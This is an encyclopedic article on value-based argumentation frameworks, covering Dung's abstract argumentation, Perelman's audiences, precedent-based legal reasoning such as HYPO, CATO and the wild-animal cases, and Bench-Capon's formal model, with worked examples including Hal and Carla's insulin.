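# Value-based argumentation frameworks and the origins of value-aware agents

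## Attacking arguments and the audiences that judge them

Value-based argumentation is an approach in artificial intelligence to modelling how people disagree about what to do. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, introduced its central model, the value-based argumentation framework, in 2002 and 2003. An argument for doing something usually appeals to a value, meaning a social good or purpose such as life, property or equality. Two people can agree on which arguments conflict but rank the values differently, and so reach opposite conclusions without either having made a mistake. Part of the idea came from the law, where Donald Berman and Carole Hafner had argued in 1993 that the purposes of the law decide the cases that precedent leaves open. Later researchers applied the idea to software agents meant to respect human values.

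Bench-Capon built his model on top of an older one that has no values in it at all.

### Dung's argumentation framework

Phan Minh Dung, then at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, asked when it is reasonable to accept an argument, given that other arguments count against it. His paper *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and a small quarrel.

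A woman and a man whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. She says that her government cannot negotiate with his because his does not even recognise hers (call this argument A). He replies that her government does not recognise his either (B), so at this point both governments are equally to blame. Then she adds that his is a terrorist government (C). The exchange relies on a common-sense rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it, unless the action that caused it was justified. If C holds, her government was justified in withholding recognition, and B no longer shows that it is to blame.

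Dung throws away nearly everything in this story. He keeps a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, and calls the pair an argumentation framework:

$$AF = (AR, attacks), \qquad attacks \subseteq AR \times AR$$

In the quarrel, AR is {A, B, C}. A and B attack each other, and C attacks B. An attack means that one argument counts against another, whoever is judging. The framework doesn't record what the arguments say, who made them or how good the evidence is. Four definitions build on these arguments and attacks.

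- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks an argument in it.
- A set *defends* an argument if, whenever some argument attacks it, a member of the set attacks the attacker. (Dung's own phrase is that the argument is "acceptable with respect to" the set.)
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that does not fit inside any larger admissible set.

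Three arguments make eight possible sets. Any set that contains B together with A or C has an internal conflict, which leaves the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. Of these, {B} is not admissible, because B attacks A in return but has no defence against C. The other four are admissible, since A attacks B in return and nothing attacks C. {A, C} contains the other three, so it is the only preferred extension.

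Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be the empty set. If three arguments form a ring, each attacking the next, the empty set is the only preferred extension, because no argument in the ring is compatible with the one that attacks its attacker.

The main benefit of leaving so much out was generality. Dung showed that several existing systems for reasoning with incomplete information, and some problems from game theory, were forms of argumentation in his sense. The drawback appears in a simpler case than the quarrel.

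### Two arguments that attack each other

Before the charge of terrorism, the quarrel contains only two arguments, A and B, which attack each other. The sets {A} and {B} are each conflict-free, and each defends itself by attacking the other. They cannot be combined, so the framework has two preferred extensions. Dung's own example of this pattern is the Nixon diamond, a standard puzzle in which Richard Nixon was a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist, and a Republican, so presumably not one.

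A reasoner who faces several preferred extensions can be more or less generous. In 2002 Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, gave names to the two extremes. Credulous acceptance asks only that some preferred extension contain the argument, while sceptical acceptance asks that all of them do. On Nixon, a credulous reasoner may take either view and a sceptical reasoner takes neither. (Dung used "skeptical" for something stricter. His sceptic starts from the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever those defend, and repeats until there is no more to add. With Nixon this procedure never gets started.)

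A sceptic can sometimes get an answer despite a tie. Bench-Capon's 2003 journal article, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives a case in which nobody knows whether a proposition P is true, but Q follows whether P is true or false. One preferred extension contains P, another contains its denial, and both contain Q. One person can therefore argue another into accepting Q, but neither can argue the other into accepting P. Bench-Capon comments that P is an empirical matter, so somebody has to investigate it.

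That remedy works for factual disagreements, but not for Bench-Capon's other recurring example, which is about tax. One person argues that the government should raise income tax because doing so would promote social equality. Another argues that it should not, because people deserve a reward for enterprise. The arguments attack each other, so the framework has two preferred extensions, one for each side. Investigating the facts cannot settle the dispute, because Bench-Capon stipulates that both people expect the same effects from the tax and regard both equality and enterprise as good. Real disputes about tax usually also involve disagreement over its effects, but the stipulation isolates the difference in values. Each person can accept that the other's argument is sound and still disagree about which good matters more, and Dung's framework has no way to represent that disagreement.

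Bench-Capon thought it reasonable for Dung's model to leave two arguments tied, because the reason for choosing between them may lie in information that the model leaves out. He proposed restoring some of that information.

Dung's paper does use preferences in its treatment of the stable marriage problem, where equal numbers of men and women must be married off so that no man and woman would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Dung treats each possible couple as an argument. One couple attacks another if they share a member who prefers their partner in the attacking couple. Preferences only determine which attacks exist, so a group of people with different preferences would need a different framework. The tax dispute instead requires a single set of arguments and attacks that two people can both recognise but judge differently.

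### Perelman's audiences

Chaïm Perelman, whose academic roots were in jurisprudence, had thought about this kind of dispute for decades. He at first wanted a logic of value judgements but, according to ICAR's *Values 1*, an encyclopedic entry on his theory, he concluded to his surprise that there was none. When two statements of fact contradict each other, one of them is false, but when one person calls a thing beautiful and another calls it ugly, both may have good arguments. Checking cannot show that one of the values at stake is an error, so people can only rank them. Perelman also rejected any calculus that would fix the ranking for everybody, including Jeremy Bentham's sums of pleasure and pain. The numerical measures of value alignment that researchers began to devise after 2015 are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

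Chaïm Perelman turned from logic to rhetoric. He and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published a treatise in French in 1958, and University of Notre Dame Press published it in English as *The New Rhetoric* in 1969. *The New Rhetoric* holds that a speaker argues to win the assent of particular people, so argument is "relative to the audience to be influenced". Much of an argument's persuasive force comes from the values its audience already holds.

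Bench-Capon several times quotes a later remark of Perelman's that people who oppose each other over a decision are arguing about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what the values mean and how to read the facts. They do not disagree because they "commit some error of logic or calculation". Perelman's model for this was the courtroom, where the parties appeal to different values and may both argue soundly, but the judge has to prefer one argument. The judge must then justify that preference to the losing party, to fellow judges and to the public, so it cannot be a whim. Perelman thought that judges take guidance from the values the legislature set out to protect.

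*Agreeing to Differ*, a companion paper by Bench-Capon, makes the same point more formally by treating an argument's success as a function of both the argument and the audience. Its example is funding for British universities. Academics argue that standards will fall without more money. The government replies that more money would mean higher taxes, and considers the matter settled. The academics recognise that this reply attacks their argument, but they deny that it is strong enough to defeat it. Bench-Capon reserves "defeat" for an attack that succeeds for a given audience, and the value-based framework is built on this distinction between attack and defeat. Verheij's *Arguments About Values* (2013) suggests calling the audiences in the tax dispute Labour and Conservative. The enterprise argument attacks the equality argument for both parties but defeats it only for the Conservatives.

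These ideas reached computing partly through Floriana Grasso, who had used Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca in her research on arguing with people about their health. Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, trace some of Bench-Capon's interest to her. Facts alone often fail to persuade people about their health. Atkinson and Wyner write that a person may accept all the facts behind a decision and still refuse to act, because the action does not support the values she holds.

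For Perelman, an audience is the speaker's mental picture of the listeners, and *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) stresses that he wanted this picture to match their actual psychology as closely as possible. He also gave an important role to a "universal audience", an ideal of reasonable people in general that a speaker keeps in mind while addressing particular people. Bench-Capon kept only the audience's value ordering, a ranking that says which values it prefers to which, so two groups with the same ordering are the same audience in his model. This omits much of Perelman's concept but has the advantage that a program can store it.

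### Searle's direction of fit

Perelman observed that reasonable people go on disagreeing about decisions, but he does not explain why they are entitled to, when they are not entitled to do the same about the date of a battle. The usual answer in this literature comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose *Rationality in Action* appeared in 2001. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, name Searle and Perelman as the two key influences.

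The answer depends on what Searle calls direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world. There is one actual world with one history, so a question about the present or the past has a right answer, and two people with complete information ought to reach it. Letting their preferences influence that answer would be wishful thinking. When people act, however, they try to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and people who want different ones will choose different actions even if neither holds a false belief. Searle says that "perfectly rational agents operating with perfect information" would still disagree, because their values and interests may differ and each set may be rationally acceptable.

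Applied to tax, this separates two questions that people tend to confuse in heated arguments. How a tax rise would affect equality and enterprise is a matter of belief, which evidence can settle, at least in principle. Whether to live in the more equal country or the more enterprising one is a matter of choice. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare such choices to preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate, which others may find strange but can hardly call irrational. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because people have to justify a ranking of values, unlike a taste in ice cream, to those who must live with it. A ranking can also be rational and still be bad. On Searle's argument, more information and better logic cannot be expected to bring everyone to the same ranking.

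Atkinson and Bench-Capon extend the point to courts. A judge reads the precedents to fit a decision to existing law. When the precedents leave the case open, the judge is also choosing what the law will be, because the decision will become a precedent. Disagreement is then normal, even among experts who have read the same papers. The US Supreme Court, for example, split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018.

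Bench-Capon probably drew on Searle only after developing the framework, as support for it. The 2003 article cites Perelman but not Searle, though it contains Searle's idea in another form. Bench-Capon writes there that a practical argument is one for doing an action in certain circumstances because it would promote some good. An opponent can dispute the circumstances or deny that the action would have that effect, just as in an argument about facts. The opponent can also reply in two ways that have no counterpart in a factual dispute, by denying that the good is worth promoting or by pointing to a rival action that promotes a better one. Searle, like Perelman, also gave up on finding a logic for practical reasoning. One chapter of his *Rationality in Action*, as listed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is titled "Why There is no Deductive Logic of Practical Reason".

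### Norms, and agents that act for people

A multiagent system is a group of agents, usually programs, that each choose their own actions and whose actions affect one another. A norm is a rule that permits, forbids, requires, rewards or penalises actions in such a system. Norms and values both guide behaviour, but Atkinson and Wyner distinguish them by generality. A norm usually concerns specific actions or situations, while a value holds across situations and is ranked by importance. For example, a rule that everyone must pay a certain rate of income tax is a norm. Equality and enterprise are values, and the rule may promote (serve) one and demote (set back) the other.

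Ranked values matter to such agents because an agent that acts for somebody has to make choices that the facts often don't settle. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, Sarah cannot afford both a new car and a holiday, so the argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday. She prefers the holiday, so she ignores the attack and keeps her current car. Jeremy, who loves cars, has the same budget and hears the same arguments, but he gives up the holiday. A program booking for either of them could know every price and date and still choose wrongly unless it also knew how that person ranked the two. *Generating Intentions Through Argumentation*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, took a step towards such a program by adding value functions to a standard design for software agents, which represents an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. When several agents share a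 society, the choice affects all of them, because a norm such as the tax rate binds both Sarah and Jeremy, however differently they rank what it promotes.

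## Purposes and values in legal case reasoning, 1987 to 2003

Bench-Capon's idea of ranking values grew out of work on legal reasoning. In the 1980s and 1990s, several research groups wrote programs that argued about legal cases from precedent. These programs often produced two good opposing arguments and no basis for choosing between them. Some researchers concluded that the choice had to depend on the law's purpose. In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), Bench-Capon and Sartor trace this idea in their field to Anne Gardner. In 1987 she reported the view of Lon Fuller and other legal philosophers that applying a legal term raises an ethical question as well as a question of meaning, and that answering it requires considering the purpose of the rule.

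In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon borrows a story from Perelman. A sign at a Polish railway station barred people with dogs from the stairs, and the station master refused to let a peasant pass with a bear on a leash. The bear differed from a dog in being bigger and fiercer. If the rule exists for the comfort of other passengers, those differences strengthen the case for excluding the bear. Someone who knew only the wording of the sign could not tell which differences mattered.

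### HYPO and CATO

Kevin Ashley built HYPO, the most influential of the early programs, with his supervisor Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts, and they presented it in 1987. In *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1988) describes its task as adversarial reasoning, meaning that it produces arguments for both sides. Rissland, Ashley and Branting credit such work with helping to start case-based reasoning as a branch of artificial intelligence.

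An argument in HYPO has three turns. One party cites a precedent decided for its side, the other party responds, and the first party tries to rebut the response. The best precedent to cite is the one that has the most in common with the current case. The opponent can respond with a counterexample, meaning a comparable case decided the other way, or can distinguish the precedent by pointing to a difference. The difference might be something that helped the winner of the precedent but is missing from the current case, or something that helps the opponent in the current case but was missing from the precedent.

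HYPO described cases by *dimensions*, scales running from the best position for one party to the best position for the other. Vincent Aleven's CATO, which grew out of work with Ashley, used *factors* instead. A factor is a stereotyped pattern of fact that a case either has or lacks, and that favours one side. Suppose a court must decide whether a hunter possessed an animal. A dimension could run from no contact, through seeing the animal, starting it from cover, wounding it and mortally wounding it, to capturing it. The corresponding factor only records whether he caught it. Factors lose some detail, but they are simpler, and most later researchers adopted them.

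CATO also grouped its factors under more abstract ones. An advocate could then play down a difference between two cases by arguing that they were alike at the more abstract level, or emphasize it by arguing that they were not. Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that the program still left its user to decide whether the difference was important. HYPO had no means of deciding this either, and three old cases that American law schools use for teaching show the limitation clearly.

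### Three disputes over wild animals

In each case the plaintiff (the party suing) was pursuing wild animals and the defendant got in the way.

- *Pierson v Post*: the plaintiff was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when the defendant killed it and carried it off. The defendant won, because the plaintiff had never gained possession of the fox.
- *Keeble v Hickeringill*: the plaintiff earned his living from a pond on his own land, where he used decoys to attract wild ducks that he then shot and sold. The defendant, out of malice, fired guns from neighbouring land to frighten the birds off. The plaintiff won.
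- *Young v Hitchens*: both parties were commercial fishermen. The plaintiff had spread a net about half a mile long and closed it to a gap of a few dozen feet. The defendant sped through the gap, spread his own net and took the fish. The defendant won.

Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, used these cases in their 1993 paper. Bench-Capon recounts that they treated *Young* as undecided and argued it in HYPO's three turns. The defendant cites *Pierson*, where the plaintiff also had not caught the animal. The plaintiff replies that he was earning his living, unlike the fox hunter, and cites *Keeble* to show that a plaintiff can win without possession. The defendant answers that the plaintiff in *Keeble* owned the pond, while nobody owned the water in *Young*. The defendant also says that he acted out of business competition, not malice.

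*Keeble* shows that earning a living and owning the land, taken together, outweigh the lack of possession. The plaintiff in *Young* has a weaker case because he did not own the water, and the defendant has a stronger one because he too was earning a living, so the method cannot settle *Young* by comparing it with *Keeble*. Bench-Capon checked this with a formal method that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor had published in 1998, which turns each precedent into a rule for each side and a priority between the two rules. He found that a ruling for either fisherman was consistent with both precedents.

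### The purposes behind the decisions

Berman and Hafner went back to the reasons given in the judgments. The majority in *Pierson* wanted certainty and public order. They thought that letting a hunter claim an animal just by seeing or chasing it would be "a fertile source of quarrels" and lawsuits. Possession matters because it is clear evidence of a right. In *Keeble* the court thought it should encourage a trade "whereby the markets of the nation may be furnished". It could accept a little less certainty because a man who lives by selling ducks has shown that other people value his work.

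In *Young*, the same fish reach the same market whichever fisherman lands them, so the purpose that justified ruling for the plaintiff in *Keeble* favours neither party. That leaves certainty, which favours the defendant, as it did in *Pierson*. A ruling for the defendant may also encourage vigorous competition. The purposes also show which similarities between cases are superficial. Berman and Hafner argued that ownership of the land plays no significant part in the three cases, although the open land in *Pierson* and the private pond in *Keeble* might seem to explain the different results.

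Berman and Hafner proposed recording, next to each factor, the legal purpose that explains why it favours one side. This was part of a wider criticism of factors. Bench-Capon, in *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner*, describes three of their papers, each about something that factors leave out: the procedural stage at which a court decided a precedent (1991), the purposes of the law (1993), and the order in which precedents arrived (1995). Loui (2016) calls the 1993 paper mainly an ontological challenge, meaning one about what sorts of thing a program has to represent.

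Few people took up the challenge at first. In *The Missing Link Revisited*, written in December 1999 and published in 2002, Bench-Capon complained that the paper that posed it had inspired far less research than two others from the same morning of the same conference. He was already connecting that paper with Perelman. In *Using values and theories to resolve disagreement in law* (2000), Bench-Capon and Sartor used purposes and values to choose between competing arguments, two years before the first paper on value-based frameworks. Prakken, in *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002), found a way to express in his own system that a court should decide a case a certain way because doing so advances certain values.

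Atkinson and Wyner list judges' respect for the powers of the legislature among the purposes in the 1993 paper, but Bench-Capon and Sartor's values for the same three cases leave it out. This purpose concerns who should make a decision, and a court could cite it as a reason for not weighing social benefits at all. Bench-Capon and Sartor's values are less litigation, the enjoyment of property and more productivity, all of which are goods that a ruling can produce more or less of.

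### From precedents to a ranking of values

Bench-Capon and Sartor start from Thorne McCarty's 1995 claim that a lawyer's task in a hard case is to construct a theory of the disputed rules that gives the desired result, and then to persuade the relevant audience that it is better than the opponent's theory. In their model, a theory consists of the cases it covers, the factors used to describe them, rules built from those factors, preferences between rules, and preferences between sets of values. They describe the animal cases using four factors, each of which supports one side and is linked to a value.

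| Factor | Present in | Favours | Value served |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff was earning his living | *Keeble*, *Young* | Plaintiff | Productivity |
| The plaintiff was on his own land | *Keeble* | Plaintiff | Property |
| The plaintiff did not have possession | All three | Defendant | Less litigation |
| The defendant was earning his living | *Young* | Defendant | Productivity |

A rule takes one or more factors that favour the same side and concludes that this side should win. It gives a reason for that outcome, which other reasons may outweigh. Two rules attack each other if they have opposite outcomes. An attacking rule defeats the other unless the theory prefers the rule under attack. Bench-Capon would later build the same distinction between attack and defeat into his framework, but here it applies to legal rules and depends on a theory instead of an audience.

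A single principle connects rules to values. Write $rval(r)$ for the set of values that the factors in rule $r$ serve. Then

$$rpref(r_1, r_2) \iff vpref(rval(r_1), rval(r_2))$$

One rule is preferable to another exactly when its values, taken together, are preferable to the other's. If we know how a society ranks its values, we can therefore work out which rule should win. We can also infer the ranking from precedents by working back from the rules that won.

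A theory *explains* a case if one of its rules applies to the facts and gives the right outcome, and no other applicable rule defeats that rule. Each party to *Young* tries to build a theory that explains the precedents and gives him the verdict.

The defendant begins with *Pierson* and one rule, that a plaintiff without possession loses. This rule explains *Pierson* and would also win *Young* for him. He needs no preferences because no other rule competes with it.

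The plaintiff adds *Keeble*, along with the factor of his own livelihood. Two rules now apply to *Keeble*:

- $r_1$: if the plaintiff was earning his living, he wins (productivity).
- $r_2$: if the plaintiff did not have possession, the defendant wins (less litigation).

Without a preference between them, the two rules defeat each other, and the theory cannot explain why the duck catcher won. If the court was using these two rules, it must have preferred $r_1$, and therefore put productivity above less litigation. Both rules also apply to *Young*, so $r_1$ should prevail there and the plaintiff should get his remedy. *Pierson* is consistent with this preference, because the fox hunter was not earning his living and only $r_2$ applied to him.

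The defendant might reply that the duck catcher was both earning his living and using a pond on his own land, so *Keeble* may show only that productivity and property together outweigh less litigation. The fisherman had no land, so he can no longer rely on that precedent. This reply blocks the plaintiff's argument but does not win the case, because $r_1$ and $r_2$ are tied again in *Young*. To win, the defendant would have to assert that less litigation outranks productivity, and neither precedent supports that.

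He does better to leave the pond alone and bring in his own livelihood. Combined with the lack of possession, it gives a stronger rule:

- $r_3$: if the plaintiff did not have possession and the defendant was earning his living, the defendant wins (less litigation and productivity).

This rule beats $r_1$ if less litigation and productivity together are preferable to productivity alone. No precedent establishes that preference either, but it is hard to deny. A ruling for either side protects one fisherman's livelihood, but only a ruling for the defendant also discourages lawsuits. Following Berman and Hafner, Bench-Capon and Sartor think the judges in *Young* probably reasoned this way. However, they do not assume that a set of values is always preferable to its subsets, because values can interfere with each other, and promoting one may then be better than promoting both.

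### Choosing between theories

Both fishermen now have a theory that explains *Pierson* and *Keeble*, and the theories give opposite verdicts in *Young*. Bench-Capon and Sartor say that people judge such theories by their coherence. They don't attempt to define coherence, but they offer some considerations. A theory should explain as many precedents as possible, with more weight given to recent cases and higher courts. Its preferences should not contradict one another, either openly or by implication. It should use few factors and rely as little as possible on "arbitrary" preferences, which no precedent supports and a party adds only to get the verdict he wants.

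Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge a drawback to the preference for few factors. If a theory leaves out a factor that was present in a precedent, an opponent can introduce it and upset whatever preference the theory drew from that case, as the defendant did with the pond. Including every factor is safer, but they would include only those that past courts relied on, which means going back to the full text of the judgments.

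If *Young* is treated as undecided, the plaintiff's theory explains both precedents with two factors and no arbitrary preferences. The better of the defendant's theories explains them with three factors and one arbitrary, though plausible, preference. The defendant can fairly object that the plaintiff has ignored a relevant fact, that both men were earning a living. But the criteria don't settle how to weigh completeness against simplicity, and if anything they favour the plaintiff. Once the court rules for the defendant, *Young* becomes a precedent that the plaintiff's theory can't explain, and the theory is rejected.

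Bench-Capon had made a similar complaint about the 1998 method. He thought it excellent for reconstructing a decision afterwards but less useful beforehand, because it was unclear where the priorities came from. Values partly address this problem by giving the defendant a reason for his extra preference that a judge might accept, which factors alone did not provide. Chorley and Bench-Capon later called the 2003 account "entirely theoretical" and began to test it by experiment.

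Two theories can also give the same result in every decided case, including *Young*, but different results in the next one. Bench-Capon imagines a pond owner suing a professional hunter who kills ducks on the pond to sell them. Bench-Capon ranks property first, productivity second and certainty third. If owning the pond gives the owner something like possession of the ducks, a ruling for him serves property and he wins. If it does not, the hunter wins, because a ruling for him serves productivity and certainty. The three precedents cannot settle the matter, since in each of them the state of the land favoured the winner anyway. The two theories rank the values identically but differ over whether owning the pond means that a ruling for the owner serves property, so agreement about the ranking cannot resolve the dispute.

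### Explanation or rationalisation

A more basic worry is that a preference inferred from a decision may have played no part in making it. A judge in *Keeble* who simply disliked the defendant's malice would have reached the same outcome. From that one ruling, the plaintiff in *Young* infers that productivity outranks less litigation, while the defendant can infer only that productivity and property together outrank it. Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge this problem. On their account, the precedent supports a preference for someone who already believes that the theory in question was the basis of the decision. They compare the inference to the way observations support a scientific theory, but the comparison seems too generous for three cases and four factors, where a party can often add a preference to get the result he needs.

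The text of a judgment is better evidence of a judge's values than the outcome. Bench-Capon relies on the text for *Keeble*, where the facts alone would allow ownership of the pond to be decisive, but the judges wrote about encouraging trade. However, as Perelman stressed, judges write to justify a ruling to the people who must accept it, so their stated reasons may be the ones that sounded best. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn a society's values from court decisions, but not to a lawyer preparing the next case, who needs a theory that a court will accept, whether or not it describes an earlier judge's actual reasoning.

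The choice of factors leaves further room for rationalisation. None of the factors above favours the fox hunter in *Pierson*, yet one judge dissented because he thought killing foxes was useful enough for the law to protect. The hunter had also flushed out the fox and was chasing it. This favours him if it is described as a chase, but favours the defendant if it is described as a failure to catch the fox.

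Bench-Capon and Sartor deal with this by bringing back HYPO's dimensions in an extended version of the model. The scale of control over the animal then serves two values. A ruling for the defendant does more to discourage lawsuits by hunters who claim to have seen an animal first as the facts get closer to "no contact", and a ruling for the plaintiff does more to protect property as they get closer to "captured". Each party makes its own factors by choosing a point on the scale and an outcome that everything beyond that point supports. A new plaintiff who had wounded his fox, for example, could put the line at wounding, and *Pierson* would no longer count against him. The extension makes the interpretation of facts explicit, so an opponent can challenge it, but it also gives both sides one more thing to adjust until the theory fits.

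### Whose ranking a court applies

Bench-Capon and Sartor hold that a community shares a ranking of values, and that part of a judge's job is to articulate it. Lawyers who disagree about a case can argue over its factors, then over precedents, and finally over the values that the precedents reveal. Someone who rejects the community's ranking is trying to change it, which on their view is politics and outside the scope of argument from precedent. Rankings may differ between jurisdictions and shift over time, but Bench-Capon and Sartor assume that there is a single ranking to find within one court at one time.

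In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon discusses H. L. A. Hart's puzzle about whether a by-law banning vehicles from a park covers roller skates. He imagines a recreation ground that puts exercise first, an ordinary park that puts relaxation first and a formal garden that puts civic pride first. It makes sense to count roller skates as vehicles in the garden but not in the recreation ground, even if the by-law has the same wording in both. A visitor can work out which sort of park it is from its other rules, such as whether people may walk on the grass or must keep their dogs on leads. Bench-Capon's 2002 framework kept the idea that different rankings of values can each give a reasonable answer, but it takes the rankings as given and does not infer them from decisions.

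## The value-based framework of 2002 and 2003

Bench-Capon attached a value to each argument in Dung's framework. Given a person's ranking of those values, he could then work out which arguments that person ought to accept.

### Five parts and one rule

The usual definition comes from Bench-Capon's 2003 article. A value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, has five parts:

$$VAF = (AR,\ attacks,\ V,\ val,\ P)$$

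- *AR* is a finite set of arguments.
- *attacks* records which argument attacks which. No argument attacks itself.
- *V* is a set of values with at least one member.
- *val* is a function that assigns each argument one value from *V*, namely the value that accepting the argument would promote or defend.
- *P* is the set of possible audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values.

The notation $valpref_a(v, w)$ means that audience $a$ prefers value $v$ to value $w$. These preferences must be transitive, and an audience cannot prefer a value to itself or prefer each of two values to the other. In the 2002 workshop paper, Bench-Capon made a single ranking of values the fifth element of the framework, so each new audience needed a new framework. The 2003 version lets one framework cover every audience that judges the same arguments.

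An argument A defeats an argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's:

$$defeats_a(A, B) \iff attacks(A, B)\ \text{and not}\ valpref_a(val(B), val(A))$$

Under this rule, an attack succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. If a framework has only one value, every attack succeeds and the model is the same as Dung's. In the tax dispute, any audience that ranks equality above enterprise, or enterprise above equality, has one preferred extension instead of two.

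Dung's other definitions carry over, with defeat in place of attack and everything relative to an audience. The easiest way to apply them is to delete the attacks that fail for the audience and treat the rest as an ordinary Dung framework. A set of arguments can therefore be conflict-free for an audience even if one member attacks another, so long as the attack fails. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, paraphrase this position as "even though y, I will accept x". Sarah, for instance, can accept the argument for a new car and still choose the holiday. She cannot act on both arguments. Bench-Capon and his colleagues add that people should act only on *effective* arguments, which are accepted arguments that have no failed attacks.

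### What every audience accepts

Bench-Capon illustrates the rule with three arguments and two values, which he calls red and blue. A is red, and B and C are blue. A attacks B, and B attacks C.

If the audience prefers red to blue, A defeats B. Nothing then defeats C, so the preferred extension is {A, C}. If the audience prefers blue to red, A's attack on B fails. B then defeats C because they share a value, so the preferred extension is {A, B}.

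Both audiences accept A, so it is *objectively acceptable*, which means that every audience accepts it regardless of how they rank the values. B and C are *subjectively acceptable* because at least one audience accepts each of them. Bench-Capon calls an argument *indefensible* if no audience accepts it. If A attacked a red argument, that argument would be indefensible because A would defeat it for every audience.

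Objective acceptance differs from sceptical acceptance in Dung's framework. Without the colours, {A, C} is the only preferred extension, so a sceptic accepts C, but an audience that puts blue first rejects it. An argument can also be objectively accepted without being sceptically accepted. Suppose C also attacks A, so the three arguments form a ring. In Dung's framework, the only preferred extension is then empty, but both audiences accept A. If red comes first, C's attack on A fails. If blue comes first, A's attack on B fails, so B defeats C, the only argument attacking A. Bench-Capon proved that any ring with an odd number of arguments and exactly two values has at least one argument that every audience accepts.

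The result depends on arguments sharing values. If each argument had its own value, some audience would rank the value of A's attacker highest. Nothing could then defeat the attacker, so A would be defeated. An attacked argument can therefore be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments.

Bench-Capon and Paul Dunne suggested in 2002 that objective acceptance corresponds to acceptance by Perelman's universal audience. In the 2007 paper, Bench-Capon and colleagues use "universal audience" for an audience with no preferences, for which every attack succeeds. The two versions give different results for the three-argument example, because an audience without preferences accepts C as well as A. Neither quite matches Perelman's idea, because the formal model has no test of whether a ranking is reasonable.

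### Why each audience gets one answer

Values can break the cycles of attacks that leave Dung's framework with several preferred extensions or only an empty one. If an audience ranks all the values without ties, at least one attack fails in any cycle whose arguments promote two or more values. This is because an attack succeeds only if the attacked argument's value ranks no higher than the attacker's. If every attack in a cycle succeeded, the values could never rise from one argument to the next. They could not fall either, since the cycle returns to its starting argument, so all the arguments would have to promote the same value.

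If no ring lies within a single value, there are no rings left once the failed attacks have gone. The following procedure then finds the audience's only preferred extension:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that no remaining argument attacks.
3. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
4. Set aside the accepted and rejected arguments, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no arguments remain.

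Step 2 always finds an argument to accept, because tracing attackers backwards through a finite framework without rings eventually leads to an argument that nothing attacks. The set of accepted arguments is therefore never empty. It is also unique, because the procedure never involves a choice. It accepts an argument only when no attacker survives, and rejects one only when the audience has to accept one of its attackers. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the framework.

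The proof requires a complete ranking of the values, but the 2003 definition also allows incomplete rankings. If an audience has no preference between equality and enterprise, the attacks by both tax arguments succeed, and there are again two preferred extensions. Bench-Capon and colleagues fixed this in 2007 by stating the result for "specific" audiences, which rank every value.

The ban on rings within one value is harder to justify. Bench-Capon argues that an odd ring of this kind is like a paradox, and that an even one is a dilemma which people should resolve before they argue about what to do. He calls such a ring a sure sign of flawed reasoning. That seems too strong, because a ring can arise without anyone reasoning badly. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, the arguments for treating each patient attack each other, and both appeal to life. The model provides no way to choose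 between them.

Checking whether *every* audience accepts an argument can take much longer than checking whether one does, because in the worst case it means running the procedure once for each ordering of the values. Two values have two orderings, four have 24, and ten have more than three million. Later complexity results confirmed that the problem is hard in general. Bench-Capon did not expect this to matter much in practice, because he thought most disputes involve few values and many are a clash between just two.

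### May Hal take the insulin?

Bench-Capon's main example is a moral problem from Jules Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, but he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

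Bench-Capon starts with three arguments:

- A (life): Hal was justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
- B (property): it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- C (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Because C and B share a value, C defeats B for both audiences, so both accept A and C. Hal may take the insulin but has to pay for it. Bench-Capon takes this to be Coleman's own view.

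George Christie, who discussed the case in a book published in 2000, did not want to insist on payment. Bench-Capon represents his position by a fourth argument:

- D (life): Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. And since he would not have to pay if he were poor, he should not have to pay if he is rich.

The second step in D is doubtful, because a duty that lapses for people who cannot afford it may still bind those who can. But Bench-Capon wants to see what follows if D counts as an argument. The arguments then form a chain in which D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A.

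Suppose the audience puts life first. Nothing attacks D, so the audience accepts it. D defeats C, so nothing defeats B. B attacks A, but the attack fails because A promotes the higher value. The audience therefore accepts A, B and D. It agrees that Hal infringed Carla's rights, but thinks he was justified and need not pay.

If property comes first, D's attack on C fails. C defeats B, so A has no undefeated attacker. The audience accepts A, C and D, so Hal was justified and should pay. It also accepts that nobody should die of poverty, but for this audience that argument is not strong enough to remove the duty to compensate Carla. The 2007 idea of effective arguments gives the practical verdicts directly: A and D for the first audience, and A and C for the second.

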